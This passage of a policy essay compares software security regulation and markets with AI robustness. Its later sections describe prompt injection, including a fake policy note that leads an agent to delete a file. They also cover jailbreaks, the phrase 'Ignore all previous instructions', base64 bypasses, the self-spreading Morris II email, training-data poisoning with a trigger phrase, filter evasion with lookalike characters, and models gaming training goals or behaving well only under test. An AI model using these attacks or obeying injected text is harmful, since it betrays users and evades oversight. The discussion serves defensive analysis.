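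The encryption exemption may have done less than lawmakers hoped. Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker studied American hospitals and found that publicised data losses did not fall at those that used encryption software. Losses from insiders and missing equipment rose, and encryption does little to stop an employee who has the password.

The health rules have a weaker record. Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson found in 2014 that healthcare organisations that invested in security before a breach had fewer failures later, but the benefit was smaller when outside pressure had forced the investment. That supports the innovation-first view, though organisations that invest willingly are probably better managed to begin with. In February 2024 criminals broke into Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments, and took data on about 190 million people, using a stolen password on a remote login that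 did not require a second proof of identity. HIPAA had covered the company for years without ensuring this basic protection. It is hard to say what the financial rules achieved, because they apply nationally and there are no states without them to compare.

### The FTC as a security regulator

The FTC has come closest to imposing a general security duty in the United States. It relies on a law that bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices and does not mention computers. In 2002 it settled with the drug company Eli Lilly after an employee sent an email showing the addresses of 669 people who had signed up for reminders about their medication. Since then it has brought dozens of data security cases, which have usually ended in twenty-year orders.

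Most of these cases concern companies that lost data. But in 2013 the FTC acted against the phone maker HTC over flaws in its phones' software, and the settlement required HTC to issue patches. This came close to imposing a security duty on a software maker, but it applied only to HTC and only after the flaws had shipped.

The courts have both helped and limited the FTC. In 2015 an appeals court confirmed that the FTC could treat poor security as an unfair practice, in a case against the hotel company Wyndham, which hackers had broken into three times in two years. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it told the company to run a "reasonable" security programme without making clear what that meant. Twitter accepted an FTC order in 2011 after intruders had taken over accounts, but in July 2020 a group led by a 17-year-old tricked its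 employees and took over the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and Elon Musk. One failure does not show that the orders are useless, but no one has measured how much they help.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring security. Its Cyber Resilience Act became law in December 2024 and covers most products that contain software, from baby monitors to operating systems. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the duty to report attacks began on 11 September 2026, and the rest of the law applies from 11 December 2027.

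Under the reporting duty, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are using a flaw in its product must send a warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix, or within a month for a severe incident, such as a break-in that affects the product's security. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains the procedure. ENISA runs the website that receives the reports and passes them to the national response teams. The law now requires manufacturers to report to these teams, which had to rely on goodwill when CERT began.

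The reporting duties cover older products too. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, another law firm's guide, adds that they apply even if the manufacturer no longer supports the product. The other duties generally apply to a product sold before December 2027 only if the manufacturer substantially changes it later.

Stanislavova (2026), in *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, reports that the Act will bar manufacturers from selling products with known flaws that attackers can exploit. Manufacturers will have to ship products with secure settings, track the software components in them and provide free security updates, usually for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

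Such a law would have covered some of the weaknesses the Morris worm exploited. Sun shipped sendmail with debug mode on, an insecure setting that people had already reported to Berkeley. It is less clear whether the law would have covered the fingerd flaw, since the rule concerns known flaws and few people seem to have known about that one. The law would not have stopped users from choosing their own names as passwords, though it might have forced manufacturers to hide the password file.

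It also has some of the weaknesses of earlier schemes. Most manufacturers will vouch for their own products, as with the federal supplier forms, and only riskier products such as firewalls will get outside checks. This time, though, national authorities can order a product off the market. The detailed standards are also late. The first appeared on 18 November 2026, with more than 30 in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. More are due on 30 October 2027, six weeks before companies have to comply.

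In October 2023, more than 50 security experts signed an open letter against the draft reporting rule, arguing that a government collection of unpatched flaws would tempt both hackers and intelligence agencies. The final law lets national teams hold back details in exceptional cases, and ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* links to guidance on three of them. Given the history of export controls, the worry about intelligence agencies is reasonable.

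Nobody knows yet whether the Act works, because its reporting duty is less than three months old. Researchers could find out by comparing how quickly manufacturers fix flaws before and after December 2027, in products sold in Europe and in similar ones sold only elsewhere. The comparison will be imperfect, because a company that fixes a flaw for Europeans will usually send the same patch to everyone.

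## Whether the market delivered security

For about fifteen years after the Morris worm, most American companies and households had only the computer security they chose to buy. Rosenbaum and Garcia Quint think this worked well. They say a security industry arose "nearly overnight" and then kept up with attackers. The dates of the first products are enough to check how quickly the industry arose, but checking whether it kept up requires looking at what happened to its customers.

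### An industry older than the worm

The computer security software industry was about ten years old in 1988. *The Origin and Early History of the Computer Security Software Products Industry* (Yost, 2015) dates it to the second half of the 1970s, when the mainframe programs RACF and ACF2 went on sale. *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a chapter of the National Academies' *Computers at Risk*, cites a market analyst who found that by 1990 most sales of such programs went to organisations that regulations required to have security controls. This doesn't prove that regulation created the market, since most other organisations that needed the programs already had them by then. But rules for buyers were keeping part of the market going.

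Antivirus software appeared quickly. In January 1988, McLellan reported in the New York Times article *Computer Systems Under Siege* that viruses had been spreading among personal computers in the United States, Israel and Europe for nine months. A consultant told McLellan that there were "no general defenses", and the National Bureau of Standards planned no immediate recommendation. In September, Time's *Invasion of the Data Snatchers* named ten protective products on sale. The University of Delaware had bought six kinds of antivirus software after an outbreak, and John McAfee, who ran a small computer firm in California, was making house calls.

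Sellers responded within months, faster than the government, but to a different problem. Their programs typically guarded the places where a virus would hide in a personal computer. The worm, which struck after these products were on the market, attacked networked Unix machines and ran in their memory.

### What the customers bought

The antivirus companies were also the public's main source on how much danger it was in. In early 1992 McAfee told reporters that as many as 5 million computers might carry Michelangelo, a virus set to destroy data on 6 March. Smith's *The Little Virus That Didn't* reports that McAfee had projected this from a study of 600 sites. Charles Rutstein, a researcher at a consulting group, expected no more than 10,000 infections. On 6 March, reporters could find only a few thousand infected machines worldwide. McAfee replied that he had given a range starting at 50,000,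 and that the scare had cost him money because users who hadn't paid kept calling for help. His company still expected to take in more than $20 million that year. The warnings may have led some people to remove the virus in time, but ordinary customers could not tell which expert to believe.

The web then brought the industry far more customers. The research firm IDC put worldwide sales of internet security software at $3.2 billion in 1998, up 43 per cent in a year, according to ClickZ's *Internet Security Market Has Sunny Future*. Firewalls accounted for $442 million of this, up 80 per cent, and programs that detected intruders or scanned for weaknesses for $136 million, more than double the year before. Half the total came from software that checked who users were and what they could do, the business RACF had started. ClickZ's *Fear of Incidents Propels Security Market* gives IDC's total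 for 2000 as $5.1 billion. By 2004 antivirus software alone was a $3 billion market, according to an IDC estimate in *Endpoint Security Trends*.

These figures are rough. IDC had forecast $4.4 billion for 1999, but its growth rate for 2000 implies that sales in 1999 were about $3.8 billion. The figures also leave out services such as break-in tests and round-the-clock monitoring, which specialist firms were selling by the end of the decade.

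*Trust in Cyberspace* (1999), a report by a National Research Council committee, concluded that the security market was growing more slowly than overall spending on information technology. The committee looked at several market reports but printed none of their figures because it could not vouch for them. The slower growth may have reflected neglect, or it may have reflected progress, since companies were building protection into ordinary products, where analysts would not count it as a security sale.

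SSL is the best example of security the market delivered. Netscape put it into a free browser, and it encrypted the card numbers of people who had never heard of it. But SSL protects a card number only on its way to the shop. In January 2000 an intruder who had failed to extort $100,000 from the music shop CD Universe published thousands of card numbers from its customer database.

The committee was less impressed by firewalls. People associated them with connecting safely to the internet, and some who knew their limits bought them anyway to look secure. The committee compared this to the era of "patent medicines". Firewalls did block a lot of unwanted incoming traffic, but many organisations relied on one at the edge of the network and left every machine behind it unprotected.

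### Patches and worms

Vendors were slow to fix the holes that attackers used, most of which were in operating systems and the programs that came with them. More than a month after the Morris worm, several vendors reportedly still had no patch for sendmail or fingerd. Officials of one large vendor gave GAO their reasons for the delays. The company sold three or four types of computer, each with several versions of Unix, so one flaw could need about 12 patches. It had to check that each patch did not open a new hole. It did not know who all its customers were, because contractors had resold some of the machines. Sending a patch to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars. Vendors often left a repair for the next release, which could be six to nine months away.

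By 2001 customers could download a patch in minutes, and Microsoft had one ready before each of the three big worms of the next two years:

| Worm | Microsoft's patch | Outbreak | Days between | Computers infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 18 June 2001 | 19 July 2001 | 31 | 359,000 in under 14 hours |
| Slammer | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 185 | At least 75,000, most of them within ten minutes |
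| Blaster | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 | At least 8 million |

The counts for Code Red and Slammer are much better than the Morris worm's 6,000, which was a guess. David Moore and colleagues in San Diego monitored a nearly unused block of about 16 million internet addresses. Both worms picked targets at random, so roughly one attempt in 256 landed in the block, and the researchers could count the machines the attempts came from. Early estimates for Blaster were a few hundred thousand. The 8 million figure comes from Microsoft, which in 2004 counted the computers its removal tool had cleaned.

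All three worms used a buffer overflow, as the Morris worm had done against fingerd. Slammer was a single message of 376 bytes. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and the heavy traffic knocked out cash machines at Bank of America and an emergency call centre near Seattle. Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software, which many people did not know they had because another program had installed it. The patch had been out for six months, yet Slammer got into Microsoft's own network.

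The security industry's products did poorly against these worms. Code Red and Slammer ran only in memory, like the Morris worm before them, so antivirus programs that scanned files had nothing to find. Code Red arrived as a request for a web page, which a firewall in front of a public website has to let through. A firewall could keep the other two out of an office network, but it couldn't stop them from spreading inside once someone brought in an infected laptop. Researchers at security firms had found the holes behind Code Red and Slammer and reported them to Microsoft, which then wrote the patches. One of them, David Litchfield, had also published code to demonstrate the database flaw, and Slammer's author appears to have used it as a model.

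Code Red infected about 0.3 per cent of the internet's roughly 126 million host computers in the summer of 2001, a smaller share than the perhaps 2 to 5 per cent infected by the Morris worm in 1988. But infections mattered less in 1988, when cash machines did not depend on the network. It is hard to argue that the industry kept pace in these years, when a worm could still take over hundreds of thousands of machines through a type of flaw that had been well known for more than a decade.

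### Microsoft stops work on Windows

In January 2002, six months after Code Red, Bill Gates sent a memo to everyone at Microsoft. He wrote that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security, "we need to choose security". The company then stopped developing Windows for about two months while about 8,500 employees took security training and searched the existing code for flaws. Microsoft put the cost at around $100 million. Lipner, who had once cancelled Digital's A1 system for lack of buyers, helped manage the effort and later the permanent development rules that grew out of it.

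Some of the most useful changes were simple. Windows 2000 Server installed the web server that Code Red attacked by default, while Windows Server 2003 installed it only if the customer chose it. An update to Windows XP, released in August 2004, turned on a firewall on every machine that installed it.

No mandate required any of this. The market did apply pressure. After the Code Red and Nimda worms, the consultancy Gartner told companies hit by both to look at replacing Microsoft's web server. Government also played some part. The Air Force was complaining about the cost of patches, and in August 2002 the FTC settled a case over Microsoft's security claims for its Passport login service, but that order covered only one service and came seven months after the memo.

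Microsoft's own evidence is that Windows 2000 had 62 security bulletins about serious flaws and Windows Server 2003 had 24, over comparable periods after release. Lipner and a colleague published the figures to explain the new method, so they had an interest in the result, and a count of known flaws also depends on how hard people look. The price of an attack is better evidence. In 1972 James Anderson's panel estimated that an attack on almost any commercial system would cost under $3,000. In January 2019 Zerodium, a company that bought secret flaws to sell on to governments, offered up to $1 million for a way to take over a Windows computer without its user doing anything. Demand had grown as well, but a price that high means such flaws had become scarce.

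The results for users were more mixed. Windows Server 2003 also had the flaw that Blaster exploited, although the worm did not spread to it. Conficker began spreading in November 2008, a month after Microsoft patched the flaw it used, and infected millions of Windows computers. In May 2017 WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals, two months after Microsoft had patched the flaw in the versions of Windows it still supported. Better software from Microsoft did little for people who ran old versions or didn't install updates, and many attackers switched to attacking other companies' programs or tricking people.

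This is the best case in this history for the innovation-first view. A private company spent heavily on security because its customers were angry, and its software improved. But the change came thirteen years after the Morris worm, at a company whose software already ran on most of the world's personal computers.

### Why buyers got so little

Vendors told the 1991 committee that security was hard to sell. In one survey, only 17 per cent of sites at the thousand largest American companies used network security systems. Customers mentioned security features they would like, but vendors never heard them say they would refuse to buy a product that lacked those features. A company that added protection before its rivals could charge extra for only a year or two, because buyers soon expected it as standard. Some shops avoided stocking security products on the grounds that the subject "dampens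 enthusiasm".

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, gave the best-known explanation in his 2001 paper *Why Information Security Is Hard*. He argued that many failures had less to do with technology than with who paid for them. In his main example, cash machines, American banks had to refund a customer who disputed a withdrawal unless they could prove the customer wrong, while British banks could generally leave the customer to prove the error. The British banks spent more on security but suffered more fraud, which Anderson attributed to staff becoming careless because complaints had no effect. He was not neutral, having spent years helping customers in disputes with the banks. But the American rule shows how a law can improve security by settling who pays, without setting technical requirements.

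Anderson also applied the economist George Akerlof's argument about used cars to software. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they won't pay extra for good ones, and the good ones leave the market. In late 2001 Oracle advertised its database as "unbreakable", and within a few months Litchfield had published a list of ways to break it. Customers could not have known this from the advertisement, which would have been much the same if the product had been secure.

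Suppose that a copy of an insecure program causes $50 of harm over its life. The owner suffers $15 of it, and the other $35 is an externality, which falls on strangers whom the owner's infected computer attacks. The maker could prevent all the harm by spending another $20 per copy, for a net gain of $30. But even an owner who understands the risk perfectly will pay only $15 extra for the secure version, so the maker doesn't spend the $20.

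Now suppose the owner can't check whether a program is secure and thinks only one in five security claims is true. The owner would then pay at most a fifth of $15, or $3. Reliable testing would raise that to $15. Charging owners for the harm their machines do to strangers, without better testing, would raise it to a fifth of $50, or $10. The owner would pay the $20 only if both changes were made.

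If the maker had to pay the $50, it would spend the $20 to avoid doing so, and the owner would not need to judge anything. Software licences generally ruled this out by limiting the customer to a replacement disk, a repair or a refund. The 1991 committee thought the industry was mature enough that its "total insulation" from the consequences of failure could no longer be justified, and asked Congress to look at shifting some of the risk from users to vendors. It compared security to seat belts and exhaust controls, which few car buyers had demanded. It also warned that heavy liability could deter investors and raise prices, and it opposed making vendors pay for every error however careful they had been.

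Competition for new markets made security worse. Anderson pointed out that software tends towards one dominant product, since people want what everyone else uses and find it expensive to switch. It is therefore rational for a firm racing for that position to release a product early and fix it in later versions. *Trust in Cyberspace* had similarly found that companies in such markets cut features that customers could not easily see, usually including security. Microsoft's history fits this well, since it could stop work for two months in 2002 because no rival was about to take its place.

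Attackers also have a built-in advantage. Anderson imagined a product with a million obscure flaws and a defender who finds 100,000 of them in a year. If an attacker finds just one, there is a 90% chance that the defender has missed it.

### Insurers as regulators

Insurance seemed to offer a way around these problems. Insurers could encourage better security without a law by charging lower premiums to companies that protected their computers. The 1991 committee hoped for something like this, since insurers already took account of good locks, sprinklers and off-site backups. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market.

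The cyber insurance market grew, largely because companies wanted cover for lawsuits after data breaches, but insurers did not become regulators. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) gives two reasons. Insurers had poor data because victims kept many attacks quiet, and past claims were a bad guide to future ones because attackers changed their methods. Insurers did not foresee the jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they raised premiums sharply in response.

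Insurers could not see inside their customers' networks. Most sent long questionnaires and tested nothing. A company can truthfully answer that it requires a second proof of identity at login even if it has forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Most insurers therefore set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a careful firm paid about the same as a careless one of the same size. Some may have avoided collecting details of attacks for fear that the victims' lawyers would obtain them.

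The last difficulty was that one attack can hit customers in many regions at once. An insurer can spread its hurricane risk by selling policies in different regions, but customers in every region use Windows and the same few cloud providers. Many insurers responded by excluding attacks by governments and limiting how much cover they sold.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* takes the opposite view, crediting insurers with making a second proof of identity at login standard in many industries. They probably did speed it up, since some made it a condition of cover. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers sometimes demand particular protections but doubt that they can tell whether customers keep them in place. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that cyber insurance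 took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify what customers claimed. Insurers can usefully enforce a simple rule after heavy losses, but that is much less than rewarding good security in general.

### Was late security the right price?

None of this proves that more security would have been worth its cost. In the example above, if each insecure copy did only $1 of harm to strangers, the total harm would be $16. Spending $20 to prevent it would be a waste, and buyers would be right to refuse.

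Some researchers think the economy has coped with insecure computer systems. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko made this case most bluntly in a 2019 essay, *Cybersecurity Is Not Very Important*. He argued that the economy had grown for decades on insecure systems, and that people had coped with the losses as they do with other crime. In a 2001 British survey, 69 per cent of firms called their financial losses from online business negligible, even though two-thirds had suffered a serious incident such as hacking, a virus or card fraud, but only 148 organisations replied. Card fraud worldwide has generally run at around seven cents for every $100 spent.

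Precautions also take time and money, which are easy to overlook. Cormac Herley of Microsoft calculated in 2009 that if internet users spent even a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of fraud, their time would be worth about a hundred times what such fraud cost. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed in 2002 that, under fairly general assumptions, a firm should spend no more than about 37 per cent of its expected loss on preventing it. But their calculation counts only the firm's own losses, so a firm that follows it can still spend far too little if most of the harm is to other people.

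The losses are hard to estimate. The 1991 committee found estimates ranging from millions of dollars to billions. In 2014, CSIS and McAfee's old company, by then part of Intel, estimated that cybercrime cost the world more than $400 billion a year, or 15 to 20 per cent of the value the internet created. The GDP-based estimate that Bommasani and colleagues use comes from a NIST economist, who based it on a 2005 government survey of businesses.

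Surveys are a weak basis for estimating national losses because a few answers can decide the result. In a 2011 example from Dinei Florêncio and Herley, one person in a survey of 1,000 reports losing $50,000. Scaling up to 200 million adults then adds $10 billion to the national loss, whether or not that person is telling the truth. The FBI's internet crime centre instead adds up the losses reported in complaints, which rose from about $1.1 billion in 2015 to $16.6 billion in 2024. Better reporting explains part of the increase, and much of the money went to investment scams and similar frauds that secure software would not have prevented.

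In 2012 Ross Anderson and several colleagues tried a more careful count and found that, for many online crimes, defence cost far more than the criminals earned. One network of hijacked computers that sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners around $2.7 million, while the world spent more than $1 billion fighting spam. They concluded that people should spend less on products such as antivirus software and more on catching criminals. If they are right, sales figures are a poor measure of the industry's success, because some of the growth in sales is part of the cost of crime.

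The argument about price is strongest for the 1990s, when a demanding security rule might have slowed the web and nobody was sure what it should require. It weakens as hospitals and payment systems come to depend on the same software. It also counts the internet's vast benefits as a whole, though most of them would have arrived with somewhat safer software as well. The better comparison is between the harm each extra precaution would have prevented and what it would have cost. Some precautions would have cost so little that price cannot explain why customers had to wait for them. Sun could have shipped sendmail with debug mode off, and Microsoft could have left an unused web server switched off years before Code Red.

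Better data could settle more of this. The 1991 committee wanted a national system for tracking computer incidents, like the one for transport accidents, and in 2022 President Biden signed a law to make operators of critical infrastructure report theirs. It would also help to know what share of computers lacked each patch a month after its release, by year and vendor, and how often attackers reached those computers. Then someone could compare the harm caused by a delay in patching with the cost of avoiding it.

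Insurers may have the best records of how well particular precautions work. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' questionnaires with their later claims and found that automatically enforcing secure settings on computers was associated with the largest drop in incidents. The Air Force had done something similar with its half a million desktops. If insurers pooled such records, researchers could work out which protections were worth their price, but insurers compete and have little reason to share them.

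## Whether AI robustness is like software security

Everything so far concerns software, so it is a guide to AI only if the two problems are alike. Rosenbaum and Garcia Quint assume they are. Their example is data poisoning, but their remedy for every kind of manipulation is to let companies find and fix the weaknesses. Companies can find many AI weaknesses quickly, but fixing them and knowing that the fixes have worked is harder.

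### A hole in a program, a hole in a model

Compare fingerd, which let the Morris worm in through an overlong message, with an email assistant that obeys an instruction hidden in somebody's email.

Attacking fingerd took detailed knowledge of how the program arranged its memory, but an attack on an AI system can be written in plain English. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) includes one that got past a filter from the security company Protect AI. It was a note saying that a new company policy required staff to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain file. An AI agent that reads the note while moving a meeting may delete the file. The note looks harmless unless the reader knows that the policy doesn't exist.

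Berkeley's repair to fingerd blocked every overlong message, including ones nobody had thought of. A language model has no equivalent routine to replace, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training. The developer can train the model to resist a particular attack, or block its wording with a filter, but a reworded version may still work. Sander Schulhoff, who runs competitions in attacking AI models, says "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain". In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he criticises companies that sell AI filters, though he sells AI security training himself.

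Repairs to a model also have to be checked differently from repairs to ordinary software. Anyone who could read C could see that the new version of fingerd was safe against long messages. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, explains that ordinary software follows rules that programmers write, so its behaviour is largely predictable, while a model can behave differently on an input very close to its training examples, or even on the same input twice. Someone testing a model can only try attacks and count how many succeed. If 3,000 attempts all fail, the tester can be about 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below 0.1 per cent, but only for attacks of the kind tested, and an attacker can try another kind.

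It can even be hard to agree that an AI model has a vulnerability, whereas nobody had to argue about whether the Morris worm had got into a computer. SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from that model and that the rest contained only public information.

Attacks on AI can spread widely because a prompt that works on one company's model often works on another's, while the Morris worm could infect only two makes of computer. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built an email that made an AI assistant leak personal data and copy the malicious text into its replies, which carried it to the next person's assistant. They called it Morris II and kept it in the laboratory. But fixes can now spread faster than they did for the worms of the early 2000s. A company that runs a model on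 its own servers can change it for every customer at once, whereas the patch against Slammer protected only the customers who installed it.

Data poisoning is the hardest of the three attacks to undo. In 2025 a group from Anthropic and two British institutes found that planting about 250 documents in a model's training data could make it produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. Roughly the same number worked on a small model and on one about twenty times larger that had learned from far more text. A developer who discovers some of these documents has to find the rest and may have to retrain the model. Gibberish is a mild effect, though, and the result may not hold for subtler effects or for the largest models.

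### Six parallels

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed defence of the analogy and draws a gloomy conclusion from it. The paper, co-authored by Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI research, sets out six parallels between AI safety and computer security, three of which concern deliberate attacks.

They compare prompt injection to memory corruption, the type of attack that includes the fingerd overflow. In both, the attacker supplies what should be data and the machine treats it as instructions. The parallel is close, and it undermines the idea that software holes are easy to fix. Berkeley repaired one overflow in 1988, but Slammer used another in 2003, and Williams-King and colleagues put memory errors at about 70 per cent of the flaws people report each year. That figure is based largely on data from big vendors such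 as Microsoft, and the share may be lower elsewhere. Each patch fixed one hole but didn't prevent others of the same type. The lasting remedy was to write programs in languages such as Rust or Java, which largely rule out such errors.

AI robustness differs from software security in how it can be fixed. A programming language can separate a message from the instructions that handle it, because a computer can tell them apart by where they sit in memory. A language model takes in the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, January 2026), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan conclude that vendors can block particular prompt injection techniques but cannot block the whole class with today's models. They don't know whether anyone can build a model that is immune while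 commands and untrusted text share a channel.

Williams-King and colleagues also compare the search for jailbreaks to the search for zero-day exploits, attacks on flaws the defender does not yet know about. In both cases the attacker needs only one success while the defender has to stop every attack, as Ross Anderson argued about software in 2001. They think the imbalance is worse for AI, because a blogger can find a jailbreak while a defence takes serious research. They report that for 22 months the sentence "Ignore all previous instructions" could override the developer's instructions in OpenAI's leading models. Their description was fair in 2024 but is less true of the best-defended models now.

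AI safety training has been compared to security in the system that directs traffic between the internet's networks, which was also added late. Any network can announce that it is the best route to an address, and the original rules gave others no way to check. Developers likewise train a model on a vast amount of text and add safety training afterwards, which leaves gaps. For example, a model that refused a question in English might answer it in base64, a way of writing text as a string of letters and numbers. But changing the internet's routing means persuading thousands of separate networks, whereas an AI developer can replace its own model every few months, so the problems of adding security late are easier to escape in AI.

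The other three parallels concern models that misbehave by themselves:

- A model that exploits loopholes in its training goals resembles a network that announces false routes for its own benefit.
- A model may behave well only when it is being tested, as some malicious software does when it detects that it is running on an analyst's machine.
- Where failure would be catastrophic, developers need mathematical guarantees. NASA spent about $30 million a year on one program of 400,000 lines to keep errors extremely rare.

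The point about testing matters for robustness as well, since every figure for attacks and defences depends on tests.

Williams-King and colleagues predicted that attackers would keep winning until developers found more principled defences. Two years of evidence partly bears them out.

### Twelve defences against a patient attacker

Researchers usually test a defence on a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, thought this was a poor test because those attacks weren't designed to beat the defence being tested. They took 12 published defences and attacked each one adaptively, using the result of each attempt to improve the next.

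They did this in four ways. One used the model's internal numbers to work out which changes to the text would help the attack. Another trained a second AI model to write better attacks by rewarding it for success. A third kept the most successful attacks and had an AI model produce variations on them. The fourth was an online contest with more than 500 people. The researchers chose whichever methods suited each defence, so the rates in the table are not a ranking.

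| How the defence works | Examples | Share of adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Marks or repeats the trusted instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 96% and 100% |
| Filters suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| Filters suspicious text | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs the task twice and compares the actions | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the method |

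Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign. On a selected group of tests, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the people in the contest collectively succeeded every time.

These attackers had advantages that a criminal may lack. They had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked a filter they could see how suspicious it rated each attempt. Somebody who emails a stranger's AI assistant usually gets no feedback. Nasr and colleagues also accept that filters stop careless attackers and are worth having. But they showed that a near-zero success rate for old attacks is almost no evidence that a defense is safe against new ones.

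*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that an earlier team also got past all eight prompt injection defences it tested, succeeding more than half the time. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports a more hopeful result for a defence that uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions before the agent sees them. Few attacks got through, even when an automated tool adapted to the defence. The result would be more convincing if human attackers had also failed, in a contest like Nasr and colleagues', because the test used only that one tool. In November 2026, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) still described adaptive testing of agents that browse the web as limited in scope.

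### Which models got harder to attack

Developers have made some models much harder to break. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. The institute found a universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of harmful requests, for every system it tested. On one model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known trick for getting help with biological weapons, but on another, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack.

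The improvement was uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, contrasted five hours of work to get past safeguards against biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not noticeably safer, and differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in robustness. The institute thinks the effort a company puts into its safeguards matters most.

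*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of jailbreaking four AI models. FAR.AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, built a toolkit that combined known jailbreaking tricks and ran several hundred thousand prompts against the models in July. It then calculated the cost of finding a jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area. Jailbreaking xAI's Grok 4.5 in every area cost $58, and in hacking alone $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker would have to spend more than $14,000.

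The two stronger models may still have had jailbreaks. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's blog post, reports that the British institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 came out, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked those particular attacks. The institute's results are compatible with FAR.AI's because the institute employs experts, while FAR.AI's toolkit imitates a low-effort attacker.

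AI robustness most resembles software security in that some companies leave known weaknesses unfixed. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found has a known defence, which other developers already use. Some AI companies are selling models without protections their rivals have, just as Sun shipped sendmail with debug mode on after other people had learned to turn it off. Rosenbaum and Garcia Quint could cite the two companies that improved, while someone who favours mandates could cite the two that left known weaknesses unfixed.

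### The prompt injection rates of September 2026

AI companies publish a "system card" with each major model, describing its tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared two days apart and used nearly the same test, from the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan had collected attacks from public contests and kept about 1,800 that worked well on several models. The attacks are meant to make an agent leak private data, destroy files or send money.

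The test estimates how often an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. The rate was 1.0 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1, down from 6.5 per cent for Fable 5. For GPT-6 Astra it was 8.5 per cent, down from 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic put most other companies' models between 24 and 53 per cent. In OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of injected instructions, up from 96.23 per cent for its predecessor, so the failure rate fell to about an eighteenth of its previous level.

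These are large gains. OpenAI credits training the model to resist an automated attacker. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's special protections against prompt injection, so those protections do not explain the models' improvement. OpenAI took half its jailbreak test prompts from an attacking model it had not used in training, so Astra is less likely to have only memorised the answers. OpenAI also retests each new model on old jailbreaks, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), just as software firms check that old bugs have not come back.

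However, Gray Swan's list is fixed. Anthropic leaves out models that the contestants had targeted, because attacks tailored to a model work better on it. So the 1.0 per cent is the average rate for attacks that nobody had designed for Fable 5.1, and a patient attacker would probably succeed more often. The rate also varied by task. It was 4.1 per cent when the agent operated a computer through its screen, but only 0.3 per cent for coding.

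A small success rate can matter when an attacker can make many attempts. If an injected email fooled an assistant once in 1,000 times, which was Fable 5.1's rate for a single attempt, a criminal who sent it to a million inboxes would get into about 1,000 of them. Real attacks would be less skilful than Gray Swan's, and the email provider might block them, but a criminal can also keep trying. A repaired fingerd would have resisted the same overflow every time.

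### What happened to Prompt Shields

Rosenbaum and Garcia Quint's main example of companies solving the problem was Prompt Shields, a filter Microsoft introduced in 2024 that checks a user's request, and any documents the AI system reads, for signs of an attack. Nasr and colleagues did not include it among the 12 defences they studied, but its record elsewhere is similar.

In April 2025, researchers at Lancaster University and the security firm Mindgard published tests of six such filters, including Microsoft's. They disguised known attacks by swapping letters for lookalikes, adding invisible characters or hiding text inside emoji. The language model could still follow the disguised instructions. All the filters had weaknesses, and certain disguises got past some filters every time. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it benefits from such findings, but others can easily repeat the tricks.

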